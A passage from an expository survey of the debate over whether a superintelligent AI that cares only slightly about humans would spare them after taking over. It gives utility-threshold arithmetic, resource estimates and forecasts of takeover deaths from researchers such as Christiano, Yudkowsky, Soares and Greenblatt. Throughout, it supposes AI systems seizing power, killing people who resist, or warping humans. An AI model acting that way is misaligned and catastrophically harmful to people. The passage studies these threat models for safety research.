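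Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whose options should take priority, and that an assistant may not know what actions each bystander can take. Heitzig and Potham's formula for P would set the weights by favouring whoever has the least power, but their only experiment included only one person.

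## Powerful agents that care about humans only slightly

Suppose an agent is so capable that nobody can stop it, and it gives human welfare only a tiny weight, perhaps one part in a billion. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether people would survive such an agent. Their arguments appear in essays and comment threads and rely on rough arithmetic, with no experiments, so most of the numbers below are guesses.

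They disagree about whether the agent would care about humans at all, whether that concern would outweigh its other goals, and whether it would be concern for what humans mean by welfare. Misspecification affects only the third question. The first two depend on the size of w and on how much the agent would have to give up to help.

### What it costs to leave people alive

Scale both utilities from 0 to 1. The agent's own utility, U_A, is 1 if it gets everything it could ever get. The human term, Û_H, is 1 if everyone alive today lives well and 0 if everyone dies. If sparing people costs the agent a share c of its own goal, it spares them when w × 1 > (1 − w) × c, or

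w > c ÷ (1 + c)

When c is tiny, this condition is almost the same as w > c, which is the earlier threshold for a favour with the benefit set to 1.

Published estimates suggest that an agent would give up very little by sparing humans. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) estimates that an agent surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that killing everyone would gain an agent between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow the agent's expansion by about a month. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that preserving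 Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the agent's resources. Keeping people only as *uploads*, simulations of their brains on a computer, might take a trillionth.

If sparing people delays the agent by a month, and this loses it a billionth of the resources it could ever reach, as assumed in the table, then a weight just above a billionth would be enough for the agent to spare them. The threshold depends heavily on these assumptions.

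| Assumption | Smallest weight at which the agent spares people |
|---|---|
| Own utility is proportional to resources, and survival scores 1 | 1 in a billion |
| Survival on Earth scores only a millionth | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each of 8 billion lives scores 1, and the agent adds them up | 1 in 8 billion billion |
| Own utility has sharply diminishing returns | 1 in a billion billion |
| The same, except for 1% of the own goal | 1 in 100 billion |
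| Own goal loses 1% of its value with each year of delay | 1 in 1,200 |

The second and third rows change only the scale used to measure human welfare. If a score of 1 means that humanity gets the whole reachable universe, survival on one planet might score a millionth, so "a billionth of concern" means little without a stated scale. Christiano avoids this problem by measuring concern as the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker beings get what they want.

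Suppose the agent has diminishing returns, and its own utility from n galaxies is n/(n + 1), so a single galaxy already provides half of the maximum. If it has a billion galaxies, losing one lowers its utility by 1/(n(n + 1)), or about a billionth of a billionth. Milder diminishing returns make little difference. For example, if utility grows with the square root of resources, the threshold only halves.

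Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful agent would be so easily satisfied. If training produces a goal with a hundred parts, at least one part can probably always use a little more energy. In the fifth row, a part that makes up 1% of the goal, and whose value grows in proportion to resources, raises the threshold ten-million-fold, although the agent is still far easier to persuade than one that wants more of everything.

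The impatient agent in the last row, by contrast, loses about 0.08% of its own goal by waiting a month, nearly a million times as much as a patient agent does.

### Whether any concern would arise

An agent won't give something up for humans just because the loss to it would be small. Yudkowsky compares the agent with Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send someone $77 just because he would barely miss it. In the formula, an agent with w = 0 won't accept any loss, however small, to benefit humans. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, since Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things he could spend the money on.

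Christiano thinks it would be surprising if an agent gave almost exactly zero weight to humans. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, and he estimates that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on respecting the preferences of weaker creatures. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would pay more than that to help aliens, or to show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an agent's preferences are a jumble of many parts, as human preferences are, each part is another chance for some concern for humans to appear. Training also puts little pressure on an agent to lose a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy.

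One objection is that humans single out kindness because they happen to have it, and then expect to find it in AI. Christiano replies that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, so humans' own kindness is not what led them to the question. He grants that the objection would be fair if humans expected AI to like art.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as humans having to trade favours, living among allies, and using empathy to predict one another. As Christiano understands this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind and machine-learning systems roughly none. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because other minds will have had their own accidents, and the total of many separate factors should vary less between kinds of mind than a single factor would. Today's AI systems learn by imitating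 people, and developers reward them for appearing kind, which looks at least as likely to produce some kindness as anything on Yudkowsky's list.

Christiano does find one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution shaped human preferences while humans were not yet very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If they train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, its kindness will disappear.

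The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has kept to its position. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that picking up small preferences from whatever one comes across is probably peculiar to humans, and perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past. *Book Review*, in the AI publication Transformer, objects that the book doesn't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around.

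Recent estimates differ widely. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives a roughly 50% chance that an AI which seizes power would be slightly kind in the necessary sense. The post itself puts the chance of at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%, which includes cases where the AI doesn't care about people but someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would pay it to spare them. One reader put the chance that the AI itself would care at about 1%, and the chance of a motivation from any source at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that developers who could make an AI's concern for people last after it became superintelligent would probably also have prevented the takeover.

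Part of this gap comes from different ideas of what counts as concern for humans. The reader expected most AIs with a slight human-related goal to simulate crude copies of people that praise the AI all day. Such an AI's utility function would include a term for humans with a positive weight but the wrong content.

### Whether the concern would outweigh everything else

Christiano's argument covers only an agent that has almost nothing to gain by killing people. Participants in a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong objected that someone may care slightly about a flower and still pave over it because they want a parking space more, and that humans spend far more on meat, eggs and cheese than on protecting animals. Christiano had already allowed for such cases, noting that humans kill cows because it gets them something they want, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

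In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that an agent that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily give them a slight share of its resources. Unless they like variety, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an agent with a linear mixed objective compares options and takes the better one, rather than giving humans a share w of what it has. Whether a billionth of the reachable universe is "almost nothing" also depends on the agent, since it might still be an entire galaxy.

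The sceptical reader who gave the 1% estimate also proposed a utility function for an AI that cares slightly about humans. Killing a person scores −1, and a star that the AI can use for its own purposes scores 1,000. The reader thought that this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone, but it would kill everyone if the delay lost it a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars, and the galaxy is worth 12,500 times as much. To spare them, it would have to value each person at more than 12.5 stars.

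Greenblatt replies that an agent could care about people in two ways. It may value them at some fixed amount, which becomes negligible once it has enough resources. Or it may be willing to give up a billionth of its resources, even after learning that they are enormous. Greenblatt expects the second kind and thinks it fairly natural, since even people with broadly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter found it very unlikely that a superintelligence would keep a preference so insensitive to scale, because that insensitivity would damage many of its general abilities. But Greenblatt's position requires only that one of the agent's preferences concern how it treats those who already exist, rather than just how much of something the universe ends up containing. The agent can still care about scale in everything else.

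Even then, the concern can fail to save people. Greenblatt estimates that a small motivation to keep people alive, if the agent has one, still has about a 20% chance of not being enough, for any of three reasons:

- The agent is impatient, as in the last row of the table.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down. A month's delay costs them little as a group, but it could cost whichever one stops to protect people most of its share.
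- The agent never gets round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out very cheap, very minor aims that have nothing to do with their main work.

In a 2023 comment, Christiano lists further routes to mass death that he considers likelier than an indifferent agent taking people's resources. AIs at war with one another might take whatever they need to win. A weaker AI might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out a threat or because it can't otherwise be sure that they won't resist. An AI might also have some use for Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre, or might dislike humans. A weight of a billionth wouldn't change most of these decisions, because the agent's stake in them is far more than a billionth. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

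Greenblatt reaches a similar figure by adding up separate risks. If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt estimates about a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction. Deaths during the takeover and AIs that actively want people dead raise the chance of extinction to about 25%. The expected death toll, which also counts outcomes where some people survive, is about half of everyone alive.

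Later replies are more pessimistic. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects either few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than wait for factories to cover the planet. Levin's estimates imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. Raemon's *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (October 2025) assumes that superintelligent AI is moderately likely to be somewhat nice and that it arrives smoothly, but without extremely robust safeguards. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die out within 10 to 80 years, or have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like. If that is right, a small weight could pass the test in the formula at first and still fail it later.

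### What the concern would be for

In a 2023 reply to Christiano, Soares granted that if an agent spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He calls this property *pseudokindness* to avoid the warm associations of "kindness". But he thinks there are very many ways to "satisfy preferences".

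An agent might, for example, grant people's wishes in a way that leaves only the most careful and conscientious alive and well. It might judge people's preferences by what they do, what they say, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares expects most of these possibilities to turn out badly for people.

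This is an unusual kind of misspecified human term. The parcel robot that knew nothing about the baby's naps lacked information about the resident, but Soares's agent could know exactly what people mean by welfare and still have a Û_H that rewards something else. In that case, watching people for longer or asking them would not correct Û_H, because the agent has no uncertainty that this could resolve.

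Soares also doubts that humans show the right kind of concern. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. People who met a young alien civilisation would likewise be tempted to teach it their own values. An agent that wants to help others as they are can still choose something similar that it likes better, even when helping them would take few resources.

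Christiano answered that people trying to help a weaker species would ask it what it wanted, notice that it objected to being killed, and try something else. Respecting someone's preferences usually means leaving them some say, and this doesn't require a full theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares was more worried about gradual change, in which people agree to each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers might permanently commit themselves to their current philosophy if they could. Another participant asked why a helper with such doubts wouldn't simply leave the weaker species alone. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an agent would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

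The 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues more generally that getting some human values into an AI is different from getting all of them in at a low weight. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same best day for ever. Small preferences also interact with other preferences. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change humans too.

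The supplement lists further ways an AI might care about "free people getting what they want". It might satisfy people's wishes for revenge as faithfully as their kinder ones. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count every animal equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. It might upload everyone and leave them alone, so that whoever first masters the simulated world rules it permanently. MIRI claims that few of the many possible kinds of slight caring are good for people, but doesn't predict any of these outcomes in particular.

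If a selfish version of the agent would have killed everyone, most of these outcomes are still better than the selfish baseline. Some might not be, since life under a permanent dictator could score below 0. A higher weight offers no protection, because the condition w > c determines only whether the agent gives up resources to optimise Û_H. What it does with those resources depends on Û_H itself, so a larger w would lead it to put more resources into the same outcome.

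An opposing view is that respect for others' boundaries is a natural target that many different training processes would find. Vladimir Nesov, who also took part in the 2023 discussion, describes pseudokindness as giving people some resources and letting them develop without outside interference. In the crudest version, an agent treats people and their surroundings as a closed system and lets it run. On this view, accidents of training mostly weaken an agent's respect for boundaries and do little to change what it respects. Even very weak respect would then be valuable, because so much wealth would be available. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, similarly treats direct responsiveness to the preferences of the agents one meets as a key part of niceness, but leaves open whether AIs will have it.

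An agent that doesn't interfere within people's boundaries doesn't need to know what they are trying to do. This is an advantage over working from a list of their wants, similar to the advantage of empowerment over goal inference. But the agent must still decide where a person's boundary lies and which outside influences are acceptable. Isolation also doesn't make people safe from one another. Nesov accepts this last point, noting that humanity's present danger from AI arose on Earth.

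Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubts that a superintelligence would keep any such target after reflecting on it. Ideas like "existing", "weak" and "preference" may come to seem as confused to it as ancient gods do to modern people. People stopped finding the concept of those gods useful, without ever deciding to be cruel to them. Habryka expects to revise the idea of kindness too, and wouldn't be surprised to end up disagreeing with other humans about it.

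One reply is that an agent that cares about people, even slightly, will foresee this and avoid changing itself in ways it would now find horrifying. That is a good reason to expect some stability, but the agent will be protecting the values it already has. If its idea of kindness is slightly wrong from the start, it will preserve that idea as carefully as it would a correct one.
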